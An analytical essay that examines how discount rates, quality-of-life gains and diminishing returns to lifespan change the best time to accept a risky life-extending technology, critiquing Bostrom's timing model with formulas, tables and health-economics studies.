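A completely impatient person cares only about the present moment. Adoption gives them a 1 − p chance of a life k times as good and otherwise leaves them with nothing, so they should accept if (1 − p) × k is greater than 1. Their stopping risk is therefore 1 − 1/k. They would accept any risk below 50% if success would double their quality of life, but no risk if it would only lengthen their life.

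Anyone with an ordinary discount rate falls between this person and someone who does not discount. If u is the stopping risk without discounting, then rearranging the formula gives

p* = [ (m0 + r) × u + ρ × (1 − 1/k) ] / (m0 + r + ρ).

This is a weighted average of u and 1 − 1/k, and a higher discount rate gives more weight to 1 − 1/k. Discounting therefore raises the stopping risk if u is below 1 − 1/k and lowers it if u is above. The discount rate determines how far the stopping risk moves, but has no influence on the direction. Setting u equal to 1 − 1/k and solving for k shows that discounting brings adoption forward if, and only if,

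k > 1 + (m0 − m1) / r.

(If the risk is already low enough to adopt today, there is of course no wait to shorten.)

With life expectancies of 40 and 1,400 years, the quality ratio has to exceed 25.3 if the risk falls by 0.1% a year, 3.4 at 1%, 1.23 at 10%, and 1.04 at 50%. Faster progress lowers the required ratio because it reduces the stopping risk that applies without discounting. A larger fall in the death rate raises the required ratio because more of the benefit then comes in distant years. If success raised life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the required ratio at 1% progress would be 1.8 instead of 3.4.

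For an operation that relieves pain without lengthening life, m0 and m1 are equal, so the required ratio is 1. Discounting then favours an earlier date if the operation improves quality of life at all. Suppose an operation would make life 25% better for a patient with 20 years to live, and its risk is falling by a fifth each year. The stopping risk would be 3.7% without discounting and 6.2% at a discount rate of 5%.

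A step can also make life longer but worse, and then a high discount rate may rule it out. If a treatment raised life expectancy from 40 years to 1,400 but halved the quality of life, a person who did not discount would value it as much as 700 years at full quality and strongly favor it. Anyone with a discount rate above about 2.4% should refuse it even if it carried no risk.

Bostrom's tables for life that is twice as good after a launch agree with this calculation. When k is 2, the direction should change at a progress rate of 2.4% a year. In the table below, the waits with discounting come from his tables, and the stopping risks and the top row come from the formula.

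| Discount rate | 10% progress: stopping risk | Wait from a 50% risk | 1% progress: stopping risk | Wait from an 80% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 18.9% | 9.2 years | 70.3% | 12.9 years |
| 1.5% | 22.1% | 7.7 years | 64.2% | 21.9 years |
| 3% | 24.7% | 6.7 years | 60.9% | 27.1 years |
| 5% | 27.5% | 5.7 years | 58.4% | 31.4 years |

At both rates of progress, discounting moves the stopping risk towards 50% (1 − 1/k). At 10% progress the stopping risk starts below 50% and rises, which shortens the wait, while at 1% progress it starts above 50% and falls, which lengthens the wait. The other waiting times in these tables follow the same pattern, except where rounding hides the change.

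A higher discount rate favors an earlier launch only when k is above the required ratio. Bostrom writes more broadly that, other things equal, people with higher discount rates should prefer earlier dates, as should the old, the sick and the poor. But in his own tables with no difference in quality, a higher discount rate never brings the launch forward and often delays it. Even if life is twice as good after a launch, his claim about discount rates fails when progress is slower than 2.4% a year.

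Whether the condition holds depends on the plausible values of k, the quality ratio. The usual QALY scale stops at 1, so a person whose life now has a weight of 0.9 cannot have a ratio above 1.11. That is less than the 1.23 required at 10% progress, so discounting would make this person wait longer. A ratio of 2 is possible on that scale only for someone whose present weight is 0.5 or less. For everyone else, the ratios of 2 and 10 in Bostrom's tables assume that life after superintelligence would be far better than perfect health is today. Bostrom hopes it would be, but we cannot estimate how much better from the evidence behind QALY weights.

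### The patient with ten years to live

For the patient whose operation's risk falls by a fifth each year, the required ratio is 1.30. The table below gives the stopping risk and the best wait with and without a 5% discount rate, for the same starting risk of 30%.

| Discount rate | Life only longer (k = 1) | Life 30% better (k = 1.3) | Life twice as good (k = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20.6%, wait 1.7 years | 23.0%, wait 1.2 years | 25.8%, wait 8 months |
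| 5% | 17.9%, wait 2.3 years | 23.0%, wait 1.2 years | 29.0%, wait under 2 months |

If the operation would only lengthen life, discounting makes the best date about eight months later. If it would also double the patient's quality of life, discounting removes most of the wait. If it would multiply quality of life by 1.3, the best date is almost exactly the same at any discount rate.

Ignoring the discount rate would be a minor mistake in the other two cases. A patient who discounts at 5% but has the operation on the date that would be best without discounting loses the equivalent of about 11 days if the operation only makes life longer, and about 27 days if it also makes life twice as good. The rate matters more when progress is slow. With 1% progress and a 50% risk of death at launch, launching at once is best in Bostrom's undiscounted model. A person who discounts at 3% but still launches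 at once would lose about an eighth of the value they could have expected.

### Why a better life cannot justify every risk

As k increases, the term (m1 + ρ)/k shrinks towards zero, and the stopping risk approaches

(m0 + ρ) / (m0 + ρ + r).

This is the last section's ceiling with the discount rate added, and Bostrom notes that it holds even for an infinite prize. A better life raises the value of succeeding now and of succeeding next year by the same factor. For example, if the risk is 60% and falls by 10% a year, the chance of success is growing by about 16% a year. For a person who discounts at 3%, waiting lowers the value of success by only 5.5% a year, 2.5% from the chance of dying and 3% from time preference, so they should wait however good the life on offer is.

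This is the rule that Tannira and Bettencourt propose, with the chance of success as the growing reward. Setting the growth rate of that chance equal to m0 + ρ gives the ceiling exactly. The ceiling does not depend on the death rate after a success, and they find something similar in biology. An animal gains by delaying maturity while its fertility is rising fast enough to make up for the danger of waiting. If young and adult animals die at different rates, only the death rate of the young counts against the delay.

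The ceiling holds at every discount rate, but discounting raises it. With 10% progress, it rises from 19.2% without discounting to 34.3% at a rate of 3% and 41.6% at 5%. The last section's advice to wait at a 30% risk, even for a life a thousand times better, therefore applies only to someone who discounts little or not at all. At a discount rate of 3%, a person offered that life should adopt immediately. Adopting at a 50% risk is justified only if the discount rate is above about 8%, no matter how much better the life on offer is.

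A better life after a success shortens the best wait mostly at small values of the quality ratio k, because the gap between the stopping risk and the ceiling halves each time k doubles. With a 3% discount rate, 10% progress and a starting risk of 50%, the best wait is 11.3 years if life is no better after a success, 6.7 years if it is twice as good, 4.1 years if it is ten times as good, and still 3.6 years if it is a thousand times as good. Quality matters much less without discounting, because 1,400 undiscounted years already outweigh the present life.

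## How diminishing returns to extra years move the date

Someone who doesn't discount the future may still refuse to risk the years they already expect for a chance at many more, because they value each additional year less than the one before. These diminishing returns usually make a person wait longer to adopt the technology, since losing a given number of years would hurt them more than gaining the same number would help.

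### Surgery or radiation for lung cancer

McNeil, Weichselbaum and Pauker (1978) found this kind of caution among patients with operable lung cancer. Surgery can offer a longer life expectancy than radiation and a better chance of living five years, but the operation may kill the patient immediately. In interviews, the patients were "quite averse" to risking immediate death. When McNeil and colleagues combined these attitudes with data on survival after each treatment, radiation appeared to be the better choice for several of the patients.

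The usual measures of a treatment's success cannot produce that result. A five-year survival rate counts a patient who dies during surgery the same as one who dies after four years. Life expectancy distinguishes them but values the fourth year as much as the first. Pauker and McNeil (1981) objected that both measures ignore what patients want, and adapted utility theory, the standard theory of choice under risk, to include it. *The Clinical Utility of Utility Assessment* (1982) calls the lung-cancer interviews an important demonstration but warns that the method had problems to overcome before doctors could rely on it.

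People's choices depend on how the question is put. McNeil, Pauker and Sox (1982), in *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies*, asked 238 patients with other chronic conditions, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians to imagine that they had lung cancer and to choose between the two treatments. All three groups found surgery considerably more attractive when the figures gave the chance of living instead of the chance of dying. Surgery was also more attractive when people saw life expectancies instead of the chances of surviving to various dates, and when they knew which treatment was which. Some of the caution people show in interviews may therefore come from how the questions are worded.

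We also can't tell why a patient chose radiation, because diminishing returns and discounting both make it less attractive to have an operation that risks early death for the sake of later years.

### Power and exponential utility

Bostrom describes diminishing returns mainly with *power utility*:

u(x) = x^(1−γ) / (1 − γ).

Here x is the number of QALYs a person has ahead of them, after any discounting, and γ is the curvature. At γ = 0, every QALY adds the same value. Bostrom uses a middle value of 0.26 for γ, a low value of 0.15 and a high value of 0.35, based on studies of how people value different lengths of life.

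The coin flip that either doubles a person's remaining life or ends it shows how much caution these values of γ imply. The person should accept the bet if the chance of winning, multiplied by 2^(1−γ), is more than 1. The last column below gives the remaining life that someone with 40 years left would need from heads to accept a fair coin flip.

| Curvature (γ) | Highest acceptable risk of death to double remaining life | Years that heads must offer |
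|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 80 |
| 0.15 | 44.5% | 90 |
| 0.26 | 40.1% | 102 |
| 0.35 | 36.3% | 116 |

Even the low value of γ would make someone refuse the coin flip with one bonus year. If γ is 1 or more, the formula makes immediate death infinitely bad, so the person would refuse even a tiny risk of it, however long a life they could gain.

Moderately diminishing returns to extra years can reverse the choice between surgery and radiation. Suppose that surgery kills 10% of patients immediately and gives the rest 5.7 more years, while radiation gives everyone five years. Surgery then offers slightly more expected life, at 5.13 years. A patient who values all years equally would accept a surgical risk of up to 12.3%, but a patient with diminishing returns of γ = 0.26 would accept only up to 9.2% and should therefore choose radiation.

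The break-even risk falls in the same way:

p = 1 − [ (m1 + ρ) / (k × (m0 + ρ)) ]^(1−γ).

For someone who expects 40 more years without adoption and 1,400 after a success, a curvature of 0.26 lowers the highest acceptable risk of death only from 97.1% to 92.8%. If success would add 20 years instead, the limit falls from 33.3% to 25.9%. Because x counts QALYs, curvature applies to quality as well as length. Making the same number of years twice as good multiplies their value by only 1.67. Someone who has diminishing returns to length but not to quality would need a different formula.

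Bostrom checks his results with *exponential utility*:

u(x) = (1 − e^(−κx)) / κ.

In exponential utility, the constant κ determines how quickly added life loses value. Bostrom sets it at about 0.004, which makes exponential and power utility equally curved at a total of 65 QALYs, the discounted value of a success in his main example. The two functions differ most for very long lives. With power utility at γ = 0.26, a person would accept up to a 40% risk of death to double their remaining life, whether they had ten years left or 700. With exponential utility, they would accept up to 49% with ten years left, 46% with 40, and only 5.7% with 700. Bostrom prefers power utility because it usually fits people's answers better.

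### The timing condition

The earlier calculations simply added up expected years. With diminishing returns, it matters whether those years come from a long life after a success or a short one that ends in a failed adoption. Let F be the person's total QALYs if adoption at time t fails, and S the total if it succeeds. Both totals begin today, so S includes the years lived before adoption:

F = (1 − s) / (m0 + ρ),

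S = F + s × k / (m1 + ρ),

where s = e^(−(m0 + ρ)t) is the weight that the chance of dying and the discount rate leave on life after the wait. Bostrom then chooses the date that gives the highest value of

P × u(F) + (1 − P) × u(S).

Taking the derivative shows when a little more waiting helps. The person should wait while

r × P × [u(S) − u(F)] + s × P × u′(F) − s × (1 − P) × u′(S) × [k × (m0 + ρ) / (m1 + ρ) − 1]

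is positive. For power utility, u′(x) is x^(−γ), the value of a little more life to someone whose total is x.

The three terms have plain meanings:

- *Risk removed* is the fall in the adoption risk, multiplied by the difference in value between success and failure.
- *Extra life secured if adoption fails* is the time that the person lives before a fatal attempt and would have missed by making the attempt earlier.
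- *Benefit lost if adoption succeeds* is the reduction in the person's total from starting the longer or better life later, or dying before it starts.

An extra year is worth more to someone who has fewer years of life, and a person whose adoption fails lives fewer years in total than one whose adoption succeeds. Diminishing returns therefore give more weight to the years gained by waiting before a failed adoption than to the benefit lost by delaying a successful one.

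The earlier example of a patient with ten years to live, who was waiting for surgery to improve, illustrates the size of the change. If this patient values all years equally, the best time to have surgery is after 1.7 years, when the surgical risk has fallen to 20.6%. The table below gives the three terms at that time, per year of further delay, without discounting or any change in quality of life. The unit is the value of one more year to a patient whose surgery succeeds.

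| Effect of waiting longer | γ = 0 | γ = 0.26 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk removed | +1.38 | +1.74 |
| Extra life secured if surgery fails | +0.21 | +0.43 |
| Benefit lost if surgery succeeds | −1.59 | −1.59 |
| Net effect (rounded) | 0 | +0.59 |

The value of the extra life before a failed operation doubles. The value of removing risk rises by about a quarter, because failure is now worse relative to success. The best date therefore moves from 1.7 years to about 2.7 years, when the risk is 16.5%. Operating at the old date would be as bad for this patient as losing about 11 weeks of life.

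### How far the date moves

The best date no longer has a simple formula, because F and S both change as the person waits, so Bostrom finds it numerically. In his main example, the discount rate is 3% and life is twice as good after a successful launch. The table gives some of the waiting times for the three curvatures and for exponential utility.

| Starting risk and yearly progress | γ = 0 | γ = 0.15 | γ = 0.26 | γ = 0.35 | Exponential |
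|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, 10% | now | 1.8 months | 1.1 years | 1.9 years | now |
| 50%, 0.1% | now | 1.7 months | 1.9 years | 4.4 years | now |
| 50%, 1% | now | 11.8 months | 4.4 years | 7.1 years | now |
| 50%, 10% | 6.7 years | 7.7 years | 8.4 years | 9.0 years | 7.4 years |
| 50%, 50% | 3.2 years | 3.4 years | 3.6 years | 3.7 years | 3.4 years |
| 80%, 1% | 27.1 years | 30.0 years | 31.7 years | 33.0 years | 28.8 years |
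| 95%, 0.1% | 294.0 years | 294.0 years | 294.0 years | 294.0 years | 294.0 years |

If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the middle curvature of 0.26 lengthens the wait from 6.7 to 8.4 years and lowers the risk at launch from 24.7% to 20.6%. Bostrom concludes that "even substantial risk aversion does not radically alter the overall picture". That is right in this case, because a person with this curvature who launched after 6.7 years instead of 8.4 would lose less than 1% of the value available to them.

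His conclusion depends a good deal on the fact that he discounts the years before applying the curvature. After discounting, a success counts as only 65 QALYs, compared with 18 without a launch, so there is less for diminishing returns to reduce. With no discounting and no change in quality, the same curvature lengthens the wait from 9.4 years to 11.7.

With diminishing returns, the risk at which a person should launch also depends on how long they have already waited. Without diminishing returns, the person in Bostrom's example should launch once the risk falls to 24.7%, whatever it was at the start. At γ = 0.26 and the same 10% progress, they should launch at a risk of 17.9% if it starts at 20%, 20.6% if it starts at 50%, and 21.6% if it starts at 95%. A higher starting risk means a longer wait, so the person has lived more years by the time they launch. They would therefore have more total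 years of life even if the launch failed, which makes a slightly higher risk acceptable.

Diminishing returns hardly matter after a very long wait. In the bottom row, the 294 years before the launch contain almost all the discounted value the person can expect. The launch can add or remove only a tiny amount, and the utility curve is nearly straight over that small range. The person therefore launches at a risk of 70.8%, the same as without diminishing returns. This is why Bostrom finds the strongest effect at early dates.

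### Deaths during the wait

Bostrom's formula treats the risk of dying while waiting differently from the risk of dying from adoption. A patient with a 10% yearly death rate who plans to wait three years for an operation has a 26% chance of dying first. The formula counts this as a certain loss of 26% of the years after the operation, which is fairly easy to bear for someone whose total would still be large. But it counts a 26% risk of dying in surgery as a chance of getting only the years before the operation. Someone averse to gambling with their lifespan has reason to dislike both risks.

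The alternative is to apply the utility function to each possible lifespan and then average the results. The calculation below does this for three cases at γ = 0.26. Both launch cases start from a risk of 50% with 10% progress.

| Case | Wait at γ = 0 | Bostrom's method | Each lifespan valued separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch, 3% discounting, k = 2 | 6.7 years | 8.4 years | 7.6 years |
| Launch, no discounting, k = 1 | 9.4 years | 11.7 years | 9.5 years |
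| Patient waiting for surgery | 1.7 years | 2.7 years | 2.0 years |

Much of the extra waiting disappears, and in the undiscounted launch case nearly all of it does. In that case, a success is so valuable that the person mainly wants the best chance of reaching it. Diminishing returns change the value of a success but not the chance of reaching it, and dying during the wait prevents a success just as a failed launch does.

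The ceiling on the stopping risk shows the difference most clearly. As a success becomes more and more valuable, Bostrom's method gives a ceiling of

(1 − γ) × (m0 + ρ) / [ (1 − γ) × (m0 + ρ) + r ].

Without discounting, at 10% progress, a curvature of 0.26 lowers the ceiling from 19.2% to 14.9%. The ceiling stays at 19.2% if each lifespan counts separately and the potential gain is an ever longer life.

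Bostrom uses curvature to represent a person's reluctance to bet their own life, and for that purpose averaging first exaggerates the delay. Averaging first is easier to defend for a planner who cares only about the average person's total, because in a large population the number of people who die while waiting is predictable, whereas a launch either succeeds or kills everyone.

### Waiting when the risk never falls

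In the basic model, a person whose risk never falls should adopt now or never. With power utility, they may prefer to wait anyway.

If the risk stays constant (r = 0), the first term of the timing condition disappears. The best date then depends on how the extra life secured before a failure compares with the benefit lost by delaying a success. Someone who faces a constant 50% chance of death may want to live a few more years before taking the risk. In Bostrom's main example, with γ = 0.26, the best wait is about 1.7 years. His table lists "Launch asap" for this case, although it gives 1.9 years when the risk falls by 0.1% a year. He may have filled in the no-progress row by comparing only an immediate launch with no launch at all.

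Waiting can even make an unacceptable gamble worth taking. Suppose that, in the same example, the risk is 65% and will never fall. Launching today is worse than never launching, because the risk is above the break-even level of 61.1%. But launching in 16 years is better than never launching, because by then the person has lived a good part of the life they stood to lose and has less at stake.

There is something reasonable in this. Someone who must undergo a dangerous operation might want time with their family beforehand, even if the surgeons are not getting any better. The power function, however, takes the idea to an extreme. As x approaches zero, x^(−γ) grows without limit, so the first moments of remaining life are infinitely valuable at the margin. Adopting immediately can therefore never be exactly optimal if it carries any risk at all. These are the best waits when the risk never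 falls:

| Constant risk | Best wait at γ = 0.26 |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1 second |
| 5% | 11 minutes |
| 20% | 3 days |
| 50% | 1.7 years |
| 65% | 16 years |

For small risks, the wait is too short to matter. At a 50% risk, launching after 1.7 years instead of today is worth about 2% more to the person, or roughly seven months of life at present quality. Valuing each lifespan separately shortens this wait to about ten months. If the person repeated the calculation when the date arrived, they would get a wait of the same length again.

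Exponential utility does not have this problem in Bostrom's example. It gives the first moment of remaining life a high but finite value, and at a constant 50% risk that value is too small to outweigh the benefit lost by waiting. This is why the exponential column shows an immediate launch even when the risk is falling by 0.1% or 1% a year.

### Counting the years already lived

The infinite value arises because the formula counts only life from today onwards. A 35-year-old who dies this afternoon has a total of zero, as if they had never lived. If x instead covers a person's whole life, everyone who faces the decision already has a total above zero.

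If the person has already lived 30 QALYs and these are added to both F and S, the 1.7-year wait at a constant 50% risk disappears, and the person should launch at once. Just 1.7 QALYs of past life would be enough to remove the wait, so even a healthy two-year-old would have no reason to delay.

Years already lived also make a person less cautious when the risk is falling. With 10% progress and a starting risk of 50%, they shorten the wait at γ = 0.26 from 8.4 years to about 7.5. For the patient waiting for surgery, they shorten it from 2.7 years to about two.

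These shorter waits come partly from applying the same curvature to total life instead of remaining life. With γ = 0.26, a person with 30 QALYs behind them and 40 ahead would accept a 46% risk of death to double their remaining life, instead of 40%. If they would in fact accept only 40%, a formula that includes past life needs a curvature of about 0.65. The wait with 10% progress then returns to about 8.6 years, close to Bostrom's figure. At a constant 50% risk, the person should still launch at once.

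## Choosing the discount rate and the curvature

Bostrom's main example uses a discount rate of 3% and a curvature of 0.26. Anyone who applies the model to their own life needs a reason to use these numbers rather than others. They also need to choose the two values together, because much of the evidence for diminishing returns to lifespan could equally be evidence of discounting.

### Whether to prefer earlier years at all

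The philosopher Henry Sidgwick argued in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) that timing alone is no reason to care more about one part of one's life than another. A headache next year will hurt as much as the same headache today. Someone who discounts at 3% a year gives a year at age 70 only 30% of the weight of a year at age 30, and at 70 they may well regret the choices they based on that weighting.

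A defender of time preference can reply that a model of what is good for a person should use that person's own preferences. This reply has some merit, since Bostrom asks what would be prudent for existing people. But few people know what a discount rate implies, and someone who finds the implications absurd doesn't really hold the preference. At a rate of 3%, for example, all the years after the first century of a life, even if they never ended, count for less than 1.7 years now.

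Derek Parfit offered a better reason for caring less about the distant future in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Someone who takes the risk and lives another 500 years may by then share few memories, projects or friendships with their earlier self, and Parfit thought it need not be irrational to care less about such a remote future self. The weight given to future years then depends on how much the person has changed, and elapsed time is only a rough guide to that. The patient in the earlier example, suspended for a century, would wake with her memories and character intact, so on Parfit's view her remaining ten years would keep their full weight.

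People may have evolved to be impatient. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, point out that an animal that may not survive until tomorrow does well to eat today. This doesn't justify discounting here, because the timing model already counts the chance of dying. For a private decision, a discount rate of zero therefore seems the best starting point, and anyone who still wants a higher rate after seeing what it implies can use one.

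### What measured and official rates include

Experiments find discount rates far above Bostrom's. *Resolving New Keynesian Anomalies with Wealth in the Utility Function* (2019), a macroeconomics paper, takes the average estimate from each of 43 studies and reports a median of 35% a year. The median was 43% in 16 later studies, most of them experiments that used real payments and allowed for a special preference for the present. Growiec and Prettner cite a 2022 meta-analysis that found a mean of about 33%, and that people are less patient about health than about money. Macroeconomic models typically use about 5%.

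At a discount rate of 35% a year, a year of life ten years away counts about a twentieth as much as a year now. In the basic model, someone with that rate would refuse a risk of death above about 7%, even to raise their life expectancy from 40 years to 1,400. Most people probably don't value their lives this way.

These experiments measure more than pure time preference. A person promised a reward next year may suspect that it will never arrive. *An anticipated surprise-hazard framework for risky intertemporal choices* (Chan and Toyoizumi, 2025) discusses several models that explain impatience this way. People may also expect to die before the reward arrives. In Growiec and Prettner's model, a selfish person with no time preference still discounts at the sum of their own death rate and the yearly risk of human extinction. With Bostrom's death rate of 2.5% and an extinction risk of 0.5%, that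 person would appear to discount at 3%.

Official rates for health also combine several things. The British Treasury's 2022 guide to appraising public policy, the Green Book, sets a general rate of 3.5%: 2% because people expect to be richer in future, 1% for catastrophes that would wipe out a policy's benefits, and 0.5% for pure time preference. For health, the Treasury drops the 2% and uses 1.5%. NICE, which assesses treatments for the health service in England, nonetheless discounts both costs and health benefits at 3.5% in its 2022 manual. In the United States, expert panels recommended 3% in 1996 and again in 2016.

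Bostrom calls 3% "standard", which is fair for health economics. But he defines his rate as pure time preference, and only 0.5 percentage points of the British rate fit that definition. The allowance for catastrophe belongs in his death rates, and the 2% for rising incomes doesn't apply because his model measures life directly in QALYs.

Using a single discount rate, even a well-chosen one, means assuming that people discount every future year by the same proportion. Bleichrodt and Gafni (1996), in *Time preference, the discounted utility model and health*, argue that this assumption is wrong both as a description of people's health preferences and as a guide to what they should choose.

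### How choices about survival reveal curvature

Researchers can estimate curvature by asking what guaranteed lifespan a person would accept in place of a gamble. *The Validity of QALYs Under Non-Expected Utility* (Bleichrodt and Pinto, 2005) describes an earlier study of testicular cancer patients. The median patient was indifferent between a guaranteed four more years in good health and an even chance of ten years or immediate death. The gamble offers five years on average, so the patient would give up one expected year to avoid it. With power utility, this answer implies a curvature of 0.24.

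But the patient might value all years equally and be pessimistic about gambles. If they treat an even chance as though it were a 40% chance, an even chance of living ten years is worth exactly four certain years to them. Bleichrodt and Pinto therefore used a method that works even when people distort probabilities.

They asked 51 economics students in Barcelona to imagine symptoms that meant disease A or disease B with equal probability. One treatment would give them 55 years if they had A but none if they had B. The other would give 45 years for A and some years for B. The students said how many years for B would make the two treatments equally good, and the median answer was 2.3. The interviewer then replaced the first treatment's zero years for B with each student's own answer, and asked how many years for B the second treatment would now need to be equally good. The median rose to 5.1.

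Six rounds gave medians of 2.3, 5.1, 8.2, 12.3, 17.3 and 22.6 years. In every round, the extra years for B had to make up for the same 10-year loss, from 55 years to 45, if the student had A. Each round's increase must therefore be worth the same to the student. The first 2.3 years were worth about as much as the 5.3 years between 17.3 and 22.6.

About 59% of the students showed diminishing returns, 27% valued years roughly equally, and 2% valued later years more. In a second experiment, 32 other students answered similar questions about living with back pain or migraine, and at least three-quarters showed diminishing returns. Power functions fitted to the answers had average exponents of 0.74 for years in good health, 0.81 with back pain and 0.75 with migraine. Curvature is one minus the exponent, so Bostrom's middle value of 0.26 matches the average for good health. Individual exponents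 had a standard deviation of about 0.15, so the students varied more widely than Bostrom's low and high values suggest.

His high value of 0.35 matches the result of a much larger survey that involved no gambles. In *A Test of the Predictive Validity of Non-linear QALY Models*, Abellán Perpiñán, Pinto Prades and colleagues surveyed two samples of the Spanish public. The paper appears to be an earlier version of the 2006 article that Bostrom cites. The first group of 977 people said how many years in full health would be as good as ten years in various states of ill health. The second group of 300 judged the same states when they lasted only one year and were followed by nine years of full health.

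If people valued all years equally, the first group's answers should have predicted the second's. For 34 of 41 states, the predictions were significantly wrong. A power function with an exponent of 0.65 reduced that to nine states. Under this function, the first year of a ten-year life accounts for 22% of its total value instead of 10%. The estimate comes from profiles that differ only in their first year, and Abellán Perpiñán and colleagues say researchers should repeat the test with longer periods. They also note that earlier studies found average exponents between 0.74 and 1.03, where an exponent of 1 means no diminishing returns.

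### The same answers also fit a discount rate

Discounting can produce all of these answers without any diminishing returns. Someone who is certain to live T more years and discounts them at ρ values them at

(1 − e^(−ρT)) / ρ.

This is exponential utility over lifespan, with ρ in place of κ. A person who discounts at 3% and a person who does not discount but has exponential utility with κ = 3% will therefore make the same choices between lifespans of constant quality, including gambles. Hansen and Østerdal (2004) likewise warn that risk aversion and discounting may become indistinguishable if every health state is chronic.

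The cancer patient who accepted four certain years could have a curvature of 0.24 and no discount rate, or a discount rate of about 8.2% and no curvature. Bleichrodt and Pinto acknowledge that discounting is a plausible explanation for their results. Exponential utility fitted the students' answers about as well as power utility did, and the median exponential estimates correspond to yearly discount rates of roughly 4.6% for good health, 4.0% for migraine and 3.3% for back pain. Bostrom's medium discount rate could therefore explain much of the evidence he bases his curvature on.

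A person can both discount future years and have diminishing returns to lifespan. For each discount rate, the table below shows the curvature that best fits the students' median answers for good health. All four combinations match the answers to within 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. The last column gives the highest risk of death worth taking under each combination to exchange 40 certain years for 1,400.

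| Discount rate | Best-fitting curvature | Highest acceptable risk for 1,400 years instead of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.28 | 92% |
| 1.5% | 0.21 | 47% |
| 3% | 0.12 | 27% |
| 5% | about 0 | 14% |

### From decades to centuries

The four combinations barely differ over the 20 or so years that the students considered, but they give very different answers for 1,400 years. The interviews do not show which is right, and neither does the Spanish survey, since nobody in it considered more than ten years.

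The choice between power and exponential utility raises the same difficulty. The Spanish survey supports Bostrom's preference for power utility, but Bleichrodt and Pinto found no significant difference in how well the two functions fit. In Bostrom's tables the two give fairly similar dates, partly because he matched their curvature at 65 QALYs. If both are instead fitted directly to the students' median answers, without separate discounting, the highest acceptable risk for 1,400 years of life instead of 40 is only about 16% under exponential utility, compared with 92% under power utility.

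People's answers may also reflect what they expect old age to be like. If a student imagines being frail at 80, the later years will seem less valuable even though the question specifies good health. Bleichrodt and Pinto doubt that this explains their results, because the curve should then have been steeper for good health than for back pain or migraine, but it wasn't significantly steeper.

Bostrom considers the "full cup" stance, the view that a life is more or less complete after about 70 years. He suspects that this view comes from the illness and loneliness that often accompany old age now, and that it would lose its appeal if people stayed young. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The study is good evidence that very old people value the coming year.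 It is little evidence of what a healthy person of 500 would give for another century, and nobody has lived long enough to know.

### Telling the two apart

Diminishing returns and discounting imply different preferences when the length of life is fixed and only the timing of a benefit changes. Suppose a woman with chronic back pain knows she will live exactly 40 more years, and a doctor can relieve the pain for one year, either now or 20 years from now. Her lifespan and her total number of good years are the same either way, so diminishing returns to the total give her no reason to prefer either date. If she discounts at 3% a year, relief in 20 years is worth 55% as much as relief now.

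Gafni and Torrance (1984) proposed measuring time preference with questions about this kind of temporary relief. *Risk Attitude and Time Preference in Health* describes a person's overall attitude to risk in health as the sum of three effects: how much they value added quantity, how they feel about gambling itself, and their time preference. A gamble over lifespan measures only the sum, but the researcher can use the temporary-relief question to measure time preference alone and then subtract it.

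The test works only if the woman knows how long she will live. Bommier (2006), in *Uncertain Lifetime and Intertemporal Choice*, showed that an uncertain lifespan and an aversion to gambling with it are together enough to make a person look impatient. If the woman might die at any time, she will enjoy the late relief only if she lives a long time, and by then she needs it less.

The effect can be large. For a person with no time preference, a life expectancy of 40 years at a constant death rate, and a curvature of 0.26, a small improvement in ten years' time is worth 17% less than the same improvement now, even after allowing for the chance that they die first. An interviewer who corrected only for that chance would report a discount rate of about 1.8%. With exponential utility, the person would appear to discount at exactly κ.

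The temporary-relief question has other weaknesses. Gafni (1995), in *Time in Health*, argues that answers to questions about timing can also reflect the order in which people like good and bad events to happen. Someone who prefers to have the pain first and the relief last might choose the later relief despite being impatient in other matters. Attema, Bleichrodt and Wakker developed a way to measure the discounting of health from choices that involve no risk, so that attitudes to gambling don't affect the result.

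### Whether Bostrom counts time preference twice

Bostrom discounts QALYs before applying diminishing returns to them. *A Note on QALYs, Time Tradeoff, and Discounting* (Johannesson, Pliskin and Weinstein, 1994) supports this order. It showed that if QALYs are to be discounted, a person's attitude to risk has to apply to discounted life years instead of calendar years. The paper allows a constant proportional attitude to risk, which power utility provides.

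The curvature values he puts into the function come from studies of undiscounted years, so they already include any time preference the respondents had. When he also discounts at 3%, he counts some of that preference twice. Abellán Perpiñán and colleagues say their estimate combines the effects of time and quantity, which are hard to separate.

The error makes people seem more cautious than they were in the answers used to estimate the curvature. Someone with a curvature of 0.26 on undiscounted years would accept up to a 40% risk of death to double a known remaining lifespan. If Bostrom's function applies the same curvature to years discounted at 3%, it predicts that they would accept at most a 34% risk to go from 10 years to 20, and 18% to go from 40 to 80.

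Health economists have found a similar problem in ordinary cost-effectiveness studies. *Double discounting of QALYs* points out that quality weights already include some time preference when they come from asking people to trade years of life for better health. An analyst who discounts the resulting QALYs at a conventional rate therefore partly discounts them twice. The paper tested the size of this effect on four hypothetical courses of treatment for type 2 diabetes and found that the discounted scores differed significantly from people's judgements of each course as a whole.

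At a 3% discount rate, the students' median answers imply a curvature of about 0.12. Bostrom's low value of 0.15 is therefore closer to this estimate than his middle value is. In his main example, with a starting risk of 50% and 10% progress, using 0.12 shortens the wait from 8.4 years to 7.5. Someone with no diminishing returns would wait 6.7 years.

The studies also measured how people value single lifespans of a stated length, which is another reason to value each lifespan separately, whereas Bostrom averages them first. Valuing them separately hardly affects whether a launch is worthwhile. In his main example, with a curvature of 0.26, the break-even risk rises only from 61.1% to 62.4%, and without discounting it doesn't change. The effect on timing is larger. If each lifespan is valued separately and the curvature is 0.12, the wait is about 7.1 years, and diminishing returns account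 for about five months of it, compared with 20 months in Bostrom's table.

However, there is an argument for more caution, because Bostrom's function may underestimate how reluctant people would be to accept a dangerous launch. Bostrom describes curvature as a degree of risk aversion, but the Spanish survey involved no risk, and Bleichrodt and Pinto designed their method so that distorted probabilities would not affect the result. Neither estimate fully includes people's feelings about gambling itself. In *An Experimental Comparison of Utility Under Risk and Utility Over Time*, Abdellaoui et al. (2013) note that under prospect theory, a leading account of how people actually choose, attitudes to risk also depend on how people weigh probabilities and how strongly they dislike losses.

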